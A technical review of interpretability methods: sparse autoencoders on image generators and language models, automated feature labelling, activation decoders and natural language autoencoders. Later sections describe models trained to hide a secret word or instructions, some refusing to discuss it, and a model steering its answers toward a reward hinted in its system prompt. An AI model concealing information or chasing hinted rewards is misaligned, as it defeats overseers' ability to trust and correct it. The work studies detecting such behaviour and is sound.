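Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, trained SAEs on Stable Diffusion v1.4, which they ran for 50 denoising steps. They used three attention blocks in the model's U-Net, one at the bottleneck and one on either side of it, and recorded what each block adds to its input (output minus input). At the bottleneck this is an 8 × 8 grid of locations with 1,280 numbers each, and every location served as a separate training example.

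Tinaz and colleagues collected the activations at the first, middle and last denoising steps, using 200,000 image captions as prompts. They trained a separate TopK SAE for each block and step, with 5,120 features and k set to 10 or 20. With k = 20, the bottleneck SAEs explained only 63% of the variance at the first step and 57% at the other two.

To find out what the features meant, Tinaz and colleagues generated images from another 40,000 prompts. One network listed the objects in each image, a second located them and a third outlined them. A feature received an object's name if the area where it was active overlapped the outlined object with an intersection over union (IoU) above 0.5. They preferred this to having a language model describe the features, since language models can miscount, misjudge positions and mention objects that aren't there. But nearly all the resulting names are names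 of objects, so a feature for a mood or an artistic style can only be named after the things it tends to cover.

These names made it possible to predict where an object would appear. For each noun in a prompt, Tinaz and colleagues compared its word embedding with the embeddings of the features active at each location, and marked the locations that were similar enough. On 5,000 new prompts, the areas marked using bottleneck features from the first step overlapped the objects in the finished images with a mean IoU of about 0.26, which for two regions of equal size means that about 41% of each lies inside the other. At that step, the model's estimate of the finished image showed nothing recognisable.

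Some of the overlap may come from common ways of composing images, such as placing the main subject in the centre. Comparing the predictions with a map of where each object usually appears would show how much of the overlap this explains. Accuracy rose until the midpoint and then levelled off, partly because the automatic outlines were often worse than the predictions. By the last step, the area marked for "church" excluded the doors and windows, which suggests that more specific features represented those parts by then.

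Tinaz and colleagues then intervened at the bottleneck. To move an object into one quarter of the image, they added the directions of its features there and subtracted them everywhere else. They applied these changes to the original activations because the SAE's reconstruction leaves out part of them. They tested ten objects in all four quarters and used a segmentation network to locate the object afterwards. A random guess would be right 25% of the time.

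To change the style, they added one feature's direction at every location. They did this on 1,000 prompts for three features, associated with cartoons, beaches and paintings. They counted an edit as a success if it increased the image's CLIP similarity to the feature's words. They also measured how much each style edit changed the whole image, using LPIPS, a perceptual distance that is 0 for identical images.

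| Stage of the intervention | Object in the chosen quarter | Style edits that succeeded | Average rise in CLIP similarity | Change in the image (LPIPS) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.007 | 0.653 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.021 | 0.385 |
| Late | 23% | 78% | 0.006 | 0.114 |

Style edits made early rearranged the picture without giving it the intended style, and those made late changed only fine texture. An attempt halfway through to move a book into one corner turned the teacup there into a book and left the original book in place.

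The 80% is good evidence that these features affect the layout, but the comparison between stages is less reliable. The strength setting for moving objects was 4,000 early, 400 in the middle and 1,000 late, so the lower settings could explain part of the drop, although the middle edits were already strong enough to distort the images. For style, Tinaz and colleagues selected the features at the midpoint, partly by looking at images, and then found counterparts at the other stages by comparing the features' word lists, which favors the midpoint. Any rise in similarity, however small, also counted as a success, and an arbitrary change to an image might cause one about half the time.

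The finding that layout settles first agrees with Yamamoto and colleagues' results from their activation decoder. The style result is harder to reconcile with Sammani and colleagues, who found that switching the prompt stopped affecting style early on. This may be because the methods differ in strength. Pushing the activations at every location can probably produce a change that the model would no longer make in response to a new prompt.

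### Newer image generators

Tinaz and colleagues suspect that the U-Net's skip connections weakened their edits by carrying information around the bottleneck. In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied two newer generators, SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt, which are transformers that make an image in a single step. They trained 150 SAEs, covering five layers of each model, three forms of sparsity (L1, TopK and JumpReLU) and five ways of preparing the activations. Some SAEs rebuilt the activations accurately while using little of their dictionaries, so a low reconstruction error doesn't show that an SAE has found many features.

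Xu and colleagues wanted users to be able to type "red dress" and get a feature that makes a dress red. For each feature, they took the 64 image patches that activated it most, each from a different image, and averaged the patches' embeddings from SigLIP 2, a network that matches images with text. They then searched for the feature whose average was closest to the query's embedding. Because a query for "red dress" can retrieve a feature that mostly represents dresses, they also tried subtracting the embedding of "dress" from that of "red dress" before searching. They excluded features active in fewer than 64 images of the collection.

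They tested this on 1,000 cases with 100 target concepts, such as colours, materials and patterns. In each case they added the chosen feature's direction inside the outline of the object and measured how much better that region matched the target text. Subtracting the plain object gave larger improvements on average, but did not consistently preserve the rest of the image better. A single feature achieved up to 86% of the improvement achieved by a reference method that could use activations from an image with the desired change.

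This figure is probably optimistic because Xu and colleagues tried several strengths and chose the best for each case, and they used SigLIP 2 both to select the feature and to score the result. In one example with a red dress, doubling the strength did not improve the match but nearly doubled the change outside the dress.

In both studies, the SAEs learned their features without words, but the researchers used words to choose which features to intervene on. The interventions show that some of an SAE's features are useful for controlling an image generator, but not that they are the only possible features. The best evidence on whether they are comes from language models and other networks that process text.

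### Different runs, different features

An SAE starts from random weights. If the activations had one correct decomposition and training reliably found it, the starting weights wouldn't matter. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK SAEs, each with 32,768 features, on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both SAEs saw the same data in the same order.

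Two SAEs can learn the same features in a different order, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm that pairs each feature in one with a feature in the other and maximizes the pairs' overall similarity. They ran it once on the encoder's weights and once on the decoder's, and counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42% of the features were shared. Among nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the others. For Llama 3 8B, a larger model, two SAEs with 131,000 features shared 30%.

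Many of the unshared features are hard to interpret, but some are clear. One feature in the first SAE responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. Its partner in the second SAE responded to short groups of characters inside longer words, and the two directions had a similarity of only 0.10. Someone who trained only the second SAE might never have found the country-name feature.

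Training for longer increased the overlap, while a wider dictionary or a larger k reduced it. SAEs with an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs, even at the same level of sparsity. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between runs to the loss function's many local optima. They recommend treating an SAE's features as one useful way to divide up the activations, not as a list of the features the model uses.

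In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at the features that fail to reappear. They trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature in one SAE had a counterpart in the others. The average was about 75%, but few features were close to it. Most reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group in almost none. The average is higher than the figure for Pythia, probably because the model, width or training differed. The matching method is an unlikely cause, because they compared each feature only with its nearest neighbour in the other SAE, and one-to-one matching gave nearly identical results.

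The unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones. They also tended to respond to spelling and punctuation. Automatic descriptions mentioned a "substring" for 38.9% of them, compared with 11.3% of the stable ones. To allow for their low frequency, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable features for every stable one, but removing the unstable features still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. This is reassuring about ordinary text, but an average over such text is weak evidence about features that matter only in rare situations.

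Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features from different runs occupy much the same subspace, even though their individual directions differ. These directions are like the rotated age and lighting axes behind the impossibility theorem of Locatello and colleagues. An unstable feature may therefore be an arbitrary direction within a subspace that reflects real structure in the activations.

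One remedy is to train several SAEs, pool their features, remove near-duplicates and build a new dictionary from the features that reappear most often. After brief further training, this dictionary explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one. The method requires several training runs and would discard a genuine feature that only one run had found.

### Width changes the units

Researchers once hoped that a wide enough SAE would contain a model's true features. Leask and colleagues identify three requirements for this: the features must be unique, the list of features must be complete, and each feature must be atomic, meaning that it can't be broken into simpler ones.

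To test completeness, they trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 features, and moved features from larger SAEs into smaller ones. The reconstruction improves if the added feature carries information the smaller SAE lacked, and gets worse if that information was already there and is now counted twice. Features with a similarity below 0.7 to every feature in the smaller SAE tended to improve the reconstruction. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no counterpart above this threshold in the smallest.

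One of these features responded to the phrase "make sure". Its nearest neighbours in the smallest SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3. Where the feature was active, the smallest SAE's average squared error was 3.29, compared with 2.70 elsewhere. The larger SAE's error rose by only half as much, from 2.23 to 2.52. The smallest SAE had apparently failed to capture the feature, rather than capturing it more coarsely.

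To test whether features are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the feature directions of the first. This "meta-SAE" described each of the first SAE's 49,152 directions with about four of its own 2,304 features. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into features for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of such components, the language model GPT-4o-mini picked the right original feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the components do not fully describe the Einstein feature.

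Like "red square", the Einstein feature combines simpler concepts, but more of them. Whether it is the right unit depends on the purpose. Someone checking what information a model encodes about Einstein would want the combined feature, whereas someone studying how the model represents nationality would want the parts. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several widths and choosing the one that suits the task. The choice of width therefore affects which concepts an analysis can report, even though the researcher specifies none in advance.

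### General features with exceptions

A wide dictionary often contains both a general feature and more specific ones, and the sparsity constraint discourages activating them together. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature for words that start with S. Describing the word "short" could take two features, one for the initial letter and one for the rest. An SAE can use one fewer coefficient by learning a single feature for "short" that includes the initial S. In this effect, called absorption, the general feature stays inactive on "short" but still responds to many other words that start with S.

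Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, provide a detailed example. They trained SAEs of many widths on two embedding models, which convert a text into a list of numbers but don't generate anything. In SAEs for one of them, Gemini Embedding 2, they followed the feature that best matched the initial letter "a" and measured how many inputs with various first two letters it caught:

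| Features in the SAE | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The SAE with 2,048 features had separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as", which activated on 87%, 89% and 78% of their cases. Its general feature no longer activated on most of these cases, but it still activated on every case of "ah", which had no feature of its own.

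Absorption makes a feature's description misleading. Someone who looks at the inputs that activate the general feature most would see only words beginning with "a" and could reasonably name it after the letter. If they then used it as a detector, it would miss most words beginning with "ab". This hardly matters for a letter, but a feature for dangerous requests could have similar gaps. Barez and colleagues describe detecting absorption by training a probe for the concept and looking for inputs where the probe responds but the feature doesn't. Training the probe requires labels, so the researcher has to suspect the right concept first.

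### Patches treated as unrelated

The loss adds up a separate error and penalty for each token of a text or patch of an image. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) shows that this amounts to assuming that neighbouring patches select their features independently. Shuffling the patches of an image would not change the loss. In real images, a patch of grass usually has more grass next to it, but the loss does not favour one feature that covers the whole lawn over several that each cover scattered pieces.

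Mencattini and colleagues studied DINOv2, a network that encodes images but doesn't generate them. They first confirmed that neighbouring patches help predict a patch's activations better than random patches from the same image do. They then built Spatial-SAE, which splits each patch's description into two parts. One part comes from the neighbouring patches, and the loss penalises abrupt changes in it from patch to patch. The other part describes what remains, such as edges and small objects.

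With TopK sparsity, the best feature for each kind of object reached 57.5% of the accuracy of a linear probe for the same object. Spatial-SAE raised this to 65.4%. It also raised a measure of how much more alike the descriptions are within an object than across its boundary, from 15.5 to 25.9. Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model that was not told which method had produced each feature, also rated Spatial-SAE's features higher.

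The reconstruction became less accurate, mainly in fine detail. The ordinary SAE explained more of the variance, by 0.11 for the smoothest patterns and 0.37 for the finest. Mencattini and colleagues consider this a good trade-off because most concepts extend over several patches, but it would be a worse one for someone studying texture.

Tinaz and colleagues also trained their SAEs on each location separately, so the same assumption applies. They noticed that several features often covered the same region, such as the food in a bowl, and suggested that the features may describe different aspects of it, such as "food" and "round". Fragmentation is another possible explanation, but nobody has yet tested Spatial-SAE's remedy on their model.

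### The data decide what is common enough

An SAE learns only from the activations it receives. If two properties always occur together in its training data, it has no basis for separating them. If a property is very rare, learning a feature for it hardly lowers the average error. Tinaz and colleagues took their prompts from image captions, so their SAEs had little chance to learn a feature for anything such captions seldom describe.

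To measure the effect of the data, Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 features on a large collection of texts and four subsets of it. One subset contained only datasets built from Wikipedia, and another contained only datasets from other sources. Depending on the pair, two SAEs shared between 26% and 59% of their feature directions. For comparison, at most 15% of the principal components of the same data matched. Sparse features therefore depend less on the data than principal components do, but many still differed between SAEs. Some of these differences would probably have appeared even with identical data, because SAEs vary so much from run to run.

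Researchers can train SAEs for a generative model on human text or on the model's own output. Cho and colleagues, cited by Gerasimov and colleagues, argue that outside text can be partly unfamiliar to the model. They report that SAEs trained on text the model had generated were more consistent from run to run. However, such data would contain few examples of what the model rarely generates.

### Variants with other constraints

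Some researchers have responded to these problems by adding constraints. Archetypal SAEs, which Fel and colleagues proposed, anchor each feature direction to typical examples derived from the data, which limits how much the directions can differ between runs. Matryoshka SAEs address splitting and absorption by dividing the dictionary into nested parts of increasing size, each of which has to rebuild the activation by itself. A specific feature that appears only in a larger part can't replace a general feature in the smallest part on "short", because the smallest part has to work without it. Gerasimov and colleagues report that an ordered dictionary of this kind, by Wang and colleagues, also made features more consistent between runs.

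Spatial-SAE belongs to the same family. Each of these designs replaces a general preference for sparsity with a more specific assumption about features, for instance that they resemble typical data, form a hierarchy or extend over neighbouring patches. The SAE should find better features if the assumption is correct, but otherwise the features may look more orderly than the model is.

### A theory of atomic features

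Peng and colleagues argue that ordinary SAEs may need only enough width and the right sparsity. They assume a strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, in which every activation is exactly h = Az. The columns of A are M fixed directions, which they call atoms, and z has at most K coefficients above zero.

They prove that if the inputs combine the atoms in enough different ways, no other dictionary can describe every activation exactly with fewer features per input. A dictionary with fewer features in total would need at least 2K features for some inputs. Their example is someone who sees a tree beside a pavement every day and invents one word for both. This saves a word when describing that scene, but describing a tree in a field takes the invented word plus another for "without the pavement", so separate words for "tree" and "pavement" would have been more efficient.

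In practice, nobody knows M, and an SAE may have far fewer features than that. A second theorem covers this case. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs in which atom i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares for all but the m most common atoms. A sufficiently well-trained SAE with m features recovers every atom for which

pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

where C is a constant. An atom therefore has to be common compared with everything the dictionary has no room for. As the width m grows, T(m) shrinks and the SAE recovers more atoms, starting with the most common.

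The theory predicts that many features of a small SAE will appear in all larger ones. Peng and colleagues found that, in SAEs with 4,096 features, 72.6% of the directions for Gemini Embedding 2 and 69.4% for the second model had a match in each of five larger SAEs, the largest with 131,072 features. This is compatible with the 657 new features that Leask and colleagues found, since a larger SAE can keep most of the smaller one's features and add others.

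A more surprising prediction is that general features lost to absorption will return in very wide SAEs, as the feature for the letter "a" did. In the red-square example, a wide dictionary with k = 2 can keep "red" active for every red thing without increasing the loss. When Peng and colleagues gave their narrower SAEs the same k as the widest ones, the dip in the middle disappeared, which suggests that excessive sparsity causes much of the splitting. But raising k to reduce splitting may also reduce the overlap between runs, as it did in Paulo and Belrose's experiments.

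The theory is promising mainly because it could have failed these tests. However, the theorem guarantees recovery of only a small fraction of a wide dictionary's features, although simulations recovered many more. It also requires k to equal K, and nobody knows K for a real model. Nearly 30% of the directions did not persist. Peng and colleagues tested only embedding models, and they suggest the residual stream of language models as a natural next step. Features that persist across widths could also reflect regularities in the data rather than units of the model's own computation.

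### A predefined form of concept

An SAE learns without a predefined list of concepts, so it can find features that nobody would have thought to look for, such as the one for country names in court citations. But its design determines in advance what a concept can be. A concept has to be a direction with a strength of zero or more, combine with others by addition, and be common enough in the training data to be included in a dictionary of fixed size. The width and sparsity level that researchers choose also roughly determine how general the concepts will be.

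Some parts of a model may not fit this form. Leask and colleagues mention a group of features in GPT-2 whose combined reconstructions of the names of weekdays form a circle. If the circle is the real unit, an SAE can represent it only in pieces, and different runs may divide it differently. Peng and colleagues reply that ordinary features can also produce such shapes when they tend to be active together, so a circle doesn't rule out atoms.

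An SAE will also produce features of the prescribed form even when there may be no meaningful ones to find. Tinaz and colleagues noticed that some features were active only in particular corners or along the edges, regardless of what the image showed. They suspect that the SAE uses these features to reduce its error when it can't find k meaningful ones.

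## Naming features and questioning activations in words

A sparse autoencoder returns numbered directions, sometimes more than 100,000 of them, and someone must work out what each one responds to. Inspecting examples by hand is slow, so researchers often ask a language model to name the directions. The autoencoder finds them without using words, but naming them brings in human concepts because the names depend on the examples, instructions and vocabulary used.

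### Automated labelling

Automated labelling usually goes as follows:

1. Researchers run the model on a large collection of texts or images and record how active the feature is on each one.
2. They select examples that activate the feature, usually the strongest, and ideally some that don't.
3. They give these to a language model, or a vision-language model for images, and ask what the activating examples share and the others lack.
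4. They attach the answer to the feature as its label, which they can then score by how well it predicts the feature's activity on new examples.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) traces this procedure to Bills and colleagues, who used it on single neurons in GPT-2 in 2023. Others later applied it to sparse autoencoders.

The non-activating examples matter because any set of examples has many properties in common. If a feature is most active on photos of dogs on lawns, its label could be "dog", "pet", "grass" or "sunny day". If the feature is inactive on a photo of a dog on a sofa, "dog" and "pet" are ruled out.

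Xiang, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *S²COPE*, tested whether such comparisons help in a related task, describing images instead of features. They trained a vision-language model to improve its own descriptions of unlabelled images, using CLIP to score how well each description matched its own image compared with the others in a batch of 1,300. When they scored descriptions without the other images, classifiers built on the descriptions levelled off at a lower accuracy.

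Xiang and colleagues' method needs no list of concepts, though the vision-language model still supplies the words and CLIP's scores determine which words training favours. Even so, in photos of skin lesions, the descriptions identified coloured calibration patches, which mostly appeared beside benign lesions and misled a classifier.

Labels based only on the strongest examples tend to be too narrow. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025), which uses recorded activations as its dictionary, shows a feature from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model at several levels of activity. The three strongest examples, all with an activation of 4.33, are programming or mathematics questions that begin "Q:How to". A labeller that saw only these might reasonably write "how-to questions on technical forums". But the feature also responds at 3.21 to a question about promoting a charity campaign,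 and at 2.00 to the ungrammatical "How make autoscroll". The paper labels the feature as the token "How". This example is hand-picked, so it doesn't show how often labels are too narrow, but the "sofa" label in *GAN Dissection* probably went wrong in the same way.

### Fixed vocabularies and captions

Researchers can also match each feature to a word from a fixed vocabulary. Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, did this for CLIP's image encoder, which isn't a generator. They trained a sparse autoencoder on its outputs and took the 20,000 most frequent English words as candidate names. CLIP's text encoder T places words in the same space as images, so each feature's direction p can take the name of the closest word:

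name = argmax over words v of cos(p, T(v))

Many of the names fit well. Images that activated the feature "asleep" showed sleeping animals of various species across four datasets, even though the autoencoder was trained on only one. Other names included "turquoise", "fog" and "smiling".

This vocabulary contains only single words, so it cannot express what a free description can, such as "the word 'How' at the start of a question". But the matching is repeatable and gives a similarity score for every name. Rao and colleagues asked people to judge features with high, intermediate and low scores. They found the names of lower-scoring features less accurate, and saw less in common among the images that activated those features most strongly. A low score is a useful warning that a name may be wrong, but it has two possible causes. The vocabulary may lack the right word, in which case a larger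 one would help, as Rao and colleagues suggest. Or the feature may have no short description, in which case a larger vocabulary would only add more wrong names. Without a cutoff, the method returns the nearest word in both cases.

The method also needs a text encoder that maps words into the same space as the activations. The inner layers of an image generator have no such encoder, so Xu and colleagues had to pass image patches through a separate network to find a feature for "red dress".

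In *Decoding Diffusion*, Zeng, Chen and Wong (2024) describe a diffusion model's activations using words from the prompts that produced them. They run the model on many prompts and record the output of the U-Net's middle layer at the first step of a fast sampler. They compare only activations from runs that started with the same noise, so that differences come from the prompts.

In one experiment, a clustering algorithm grouped the activations produced by using captions of 24,700 food photos as prompts. ChatGPT can then describe what the captions in a cluster have in common. The clusters included square dishes, takeout boxes and purple vegetables. Adding the average activation of the square-dish cluster while generating "a photo of food" put the food on a square plate, so at least some clusters correspond to directions that affect the image.

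Zeng and colleagues call this unsupervised, and nobody chose "square dish" in advance. But the captions determine which activations they record and which words can describe them. If all the images in a cluster had the same lighting and no caption mentioned it, the label could not mention it either.

The same limitation is more obvious in their study of gender. They ranked descriptions of portraits by whether the activations were closer to those for "a photo portrait of a man" or "a photo portrait of a woman". ChatGPT summarised the ranking as a difference between sharp, simple haircuts and longer, more elaborate ones. Because the ranked descriptions were about hair, the summary was almost bound to be about hair too.

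Another comparison measured how far adding a gender to the description of a profession moved the activations. For pilots, "female" moved them further than "male" by 0.047 in cosine distance, and only 1.7% of images from the neutral prompt showed women. For teachers, the difference was almost zero, and 58% of the images showed women. For most of the ten professions, a larger difference went with a smaller share of women. Doctors and chefs were an exception, since doctors had the larger difference (0.017 against 0.014) but were shown as women far more often (45% against 12%).

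### How labels go wrong

A labelling model can only describe what it detects in the examples. If it misjudges shades of red, as Moondream2 did in Barbiero and colleagues' test, it can't reliably label a feature that tracks them. Missing information causes similar mistakes. A labeller given whole images, but not the locations where the feature was active, would search for a common subject, and might well find one, even for Tinaz and colleagues' corner and edge features.

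Instructions also influence the label. Asking for a short phrase that describes what the examples have in common assumes that they share something and that a short phrase can capture it. A feature that responds to both bridges and wedding dresses might be labelled "structures and fabrics", "elegant things" or "bridge", depending on whether the instructions favour completeness, a single theme or brevity. A simple check is to give the labeller random sets of examples and count how often it still returns a confident label.

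A label can predict a feature's activity well and still be wrong. According to Šekrst and Geld, Bills and colleagues acknowledged that their predictive test can't distinguish what a neuron represents from something correlated with it, so a label may fail when the data change. For example, if every tent in a collection stands on a campsite, the labels "camping" and "tent" predict the feature's activity equally well. Testing the feature on a tent used as a market stall could show which label fits better.

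### Decoders that answer questions

An activation decoder answers questions about activations without using a dictionary of features. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced this task for language models and called it LatentQA. Their training data came from artificial conversations in which an assistant had been told to behave a certain way, for example like a pirate. The decoder received activations from these conversations and learned to answer questions such as "What is the assistant's tone?"

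Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, wanted a decoder that could handle very different questions. Their oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the language model whose activations it reads. Its prompt contains the number of the layer the activations came from, a row of question marks as placeholders, and the question. After the oracle's second layer, they add one recorded activation vector v to the oracle's own activations h at each placeholder:

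h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The formula rescales v to the length of h, so activations from different layers have a comparable effect. If h is (3, 4), which has length 5, and v is (0, 10), then v shrinks to (0, 5), and adding it to h gives (3, 9).

Training used about a million examples of three kinds. The first were Pan and colleagues' questions about instructions. The second were yes-or-no questions, such as whether a review is positive, adapted from seven classification datasets. For the third, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the recorded activations, a task that requires no labels.

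Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on language models with secrets. Some models had been trained to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it, as in the game Taboo. From activations on prompts that didn't contain the word, the oracle named it 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looks inside the model. On a task with hidden instructions, the oracle scored 59% and the best such method 52%. The oracle had not been trained on activations from a model with a secret, so it had learned something more general than how to answer its training questions. On two of the three kinds of secret, it also matched or beat the best method that used only the models' outputs. For each test, the team wrote two questions and reported results for the one that did better on separate validation prompts, so someone without such prompts wouldn't know which question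 to use.

In most other uses, the answer is also somewhere in the text. An oracle could then recover the text from the activations and answer from that, and the third training task teaches it to do much of this. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, call this problem text inversion and say it makes oracles hard to evaluate. They also list hallucination and vagueness as important faults. They changed the training data, gave the oracle more layers and adjusted the injection formula. They report that the oracle became easier to use but only marginally more capable.

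### A decoder for Stable Diffusion

In November 2026, Yamamoto and colleagues extended this approach to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the decoder. The image model's activations don't fit Llama directly, because Llama's internal vectors have 4,096 numbers instead of 1,536, and adding a token for each of the 1,024 image patches would take a lot of compute. They therefore trained a small convolutional network to shrink the 32 × 32 grid of patches to 8 × 8 and convert each cell to 4,096 numbers. The resulting 64 vectors replace the embeddings of 64 question marks in Llama's prompt and are rescaled to match their length. For the first 1,000 steps, they trained only the convolutional network, because Llama might otherwise have learned to ignore the new vectors while they were still meaningless.

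Steps 6, 13 and 21 each had a separately trained decoder. Of the five questions per image, two were about things the prompt specified and three were about details it left open. Those three partly address the text-inversion problem, because a decoder that recovered only the prompt could not answer them reliably.

At step 6, the results according to a second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, were:

| What the answering model received | Correct on details in the prompt | Correct on details left open |
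| --- | --- | --- |
| The decoder with no activations | 12.2% | 35.9% |
| The decoder with shuffled activations | 22.2% | 37.5% |
| A vision-language model with the unfinished image | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| The decoder with the right activations | 55.3% | 66.6% |

Gemini agreed with the original judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, on more than 90% of the decoder's answers. At steps 13 and 21, accuracy stayed about the same for details in the prompt and tended to rise for details it left open. The decoder beat all three alternatives at every step.

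The two controls are good evidence that the decoder uses information about the particular image. The comparison with the vision-language model is weaker evidence, because that model was not trained on these questions or on half-finished images. It scored only 7.6 points higher on open details than the trained decoder did without activations. Training the vision-language model on the same questions would make the comparison a fairer test of whether the activations contain more information than the unfinished picture.

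Yamamoto and colleagues also used the decoder to change images. They trained a small set of extra weights in the image model so that the decoder would give a desired answer, such as "Watercolor" instead of "Photography". They then measured how often the finished images showed the attribute without exceeding a limit on how much they changed, as measured by DreamSim. At the tightest limit, the success rate over eight attributes was 0.406, compared with 0.168 for Concept Sliders, which trains extra weights from a pair of text phrases. At the loosest limit, the rates were 0.812 and 0.758.

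Part of the gap at the tightest limit may come from the choice of strengths. They tested Concept Sliders at four strengths, none below the one used in training, but they tested their own method at six, including half the training strength. For watercolours, Concept Sliders rose from 19% at the tightest limit to 100% at the next, so a strength in between might have done much better.

Another experiment tested the decoder's connection to the image model more directly. It used gradients from the decoder's answers to rank 1,375 components of the image model by their importance for an attribute. It then replaced the outputs of the top components with those from a second image whose prompt differed in that attribute. Swapping the top four gave the picture the second image's attribute 56% of the time, compared with 7.5% for four random components. The decoder's answers therefore depend at least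 partly on activity that the image model uses to produce the attribute.

### How open-ended the questions are

These decoders need no fixed list of concepts, and a researcher can ask a new question without training another probe. But the question usually names a concept. If a researcher asks for a letter's colour, the decoder answers with a colour, even if the letter is built out of flowers. A general question can avoid this. The 24 fixed questions in Yamamoto and colleagues' training data include a request to describe the image in exactly three words, though such a short answer leaves little room for unexpected details.

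When GPT-5.6 Luna wrote its own questions, it was instructed to ask one question about something absent on 3% of the images and none on the rest. That is about 15,000 of 2.5 million questions, so the decoder saw few cases in which the correct answer was that something wasn't there. The team also discarded answers such as "unknown". This training encourages the decoder to name a colour or an object even when the activations don't determine the answer.

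With no activations, the decoder answered more than a third of the questions about open details correctly from expectations alone (first row of the table), even though the team had removed questions that GPT-5.6 Luna could guess with high confidence. The right activations closed just under half of the gap between this score and a perfect one. Expectations will tend to fail on unusual images, where a researcher would most want a reliable answer. Asking the same question with activations from several other images would help to expose answers based on expectations, because an answer that never changes probably doesn't come from the activations.

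The wording of an answer doesn't show how reliable it is. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) quotes a warning from the developers of one oracle that it "will frequently produce an answer even when confidence is low". It also cites a finding that about half of free-text answers are too generic to check. One remedy is to sample several answers and keep only those that mostly agree, but a decoder that guesses "brown hair" for every input would pass this test. Another is to ask yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions, which give a clearer signal but again limit the answers to predefined options.

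Training can also teach a decoder to leave something out. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained copies of Qwen3-8B to play Taboo with one of five secret words, then trained an oracle on each copy's activations. One might expect the oracle trained on the "moon" model to be the best at finding "moon". Instead, for models trained only on the game and willing to give hints, the results were:

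| Oracle's training activations came from | Named the exact word | Named it or something close |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A model with a different secret | 71% | 86% |
| A model with the same secret | 35% | 51% |

A linear probe could still detect the secret inside the oracle. Disabling parts of the oracle's fine-tuning showed that the problem arose in its middle to late layers, where the oracle turns activations into an answer. A plausible explanation is that the oracle learns to ignore a signal that is present in every training example but never part of the correct answer. The differences were smaller for models trained to refuse to discuss the secret, which were harder for every oracle to read.

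The 94% is far above the 21% that Karvonen and colleagues reported for the same game, probably because these models had no other fine-tuning data and the activations came from their own responses, including hints. Both results support training the oracle on the original model before using it on a suspicious one. This isn't possible if the original model already has the property in question. Yamamoto and colleagues' decoder could likewise have learned to ignore something that Stable Diffusion puts in nearly every image, if none of the training questions were about it.

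### Descriptions without a question

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced natural language autoencoders, which describe an activation in words without being asked a question about it. One model writes a description z of the activation h, and a second model uses only that text to produce a reconstruction ĥ(z). The first model earns a higher reward when the squared error ‖h − ĥ(z)‖² is smaller. The reconstructions explained 30–40% of the variance after initial training on summaries, and 60–80% after further training.

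The reward does not require the text to be readable, so a penalty keeps the describing model close to its initial style. Translating the descriptions into French or shuffling their points barely affected the reconstruction. Most of the information therefore seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words, rather than in a private code that the two models could have developed despite the penalty.

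The descriptions can lead researchers to things they wouldn't have asked about. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, and even before the prompt mentioned vodka. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected faulty training data and found training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language.

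Šekrst and Geld object that accurate reconstruction shows only that a description identifies an activation, not that the description explains it. Suppose a language model enters a certain state whenever it reads a recipe, because it is preparing to write a list of steps. The description "a text that mentions tablespoons" might be enough to rebuild the state, but it omits the list the model is preparing to write.

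An intervention can partly answer this objection. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number while the system prompt indicated a reward for even ones, and it nearly always gave an even number. They then changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description of the model's activations, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own. This produced odd answers more often than adding a random vector did. Šekrst and Geld accept that the state influences the choice, but not that it must be a belief about the reward. The added vector may work like a new instruction. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for the connection the description makes between even numbers and reward than for its psychological wording.

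Many specific claims in the descriptions are false. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that did not appear in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about themes were more reliable than claims about details, and that claims that reappeared at neighbouring tokens were more often true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training.

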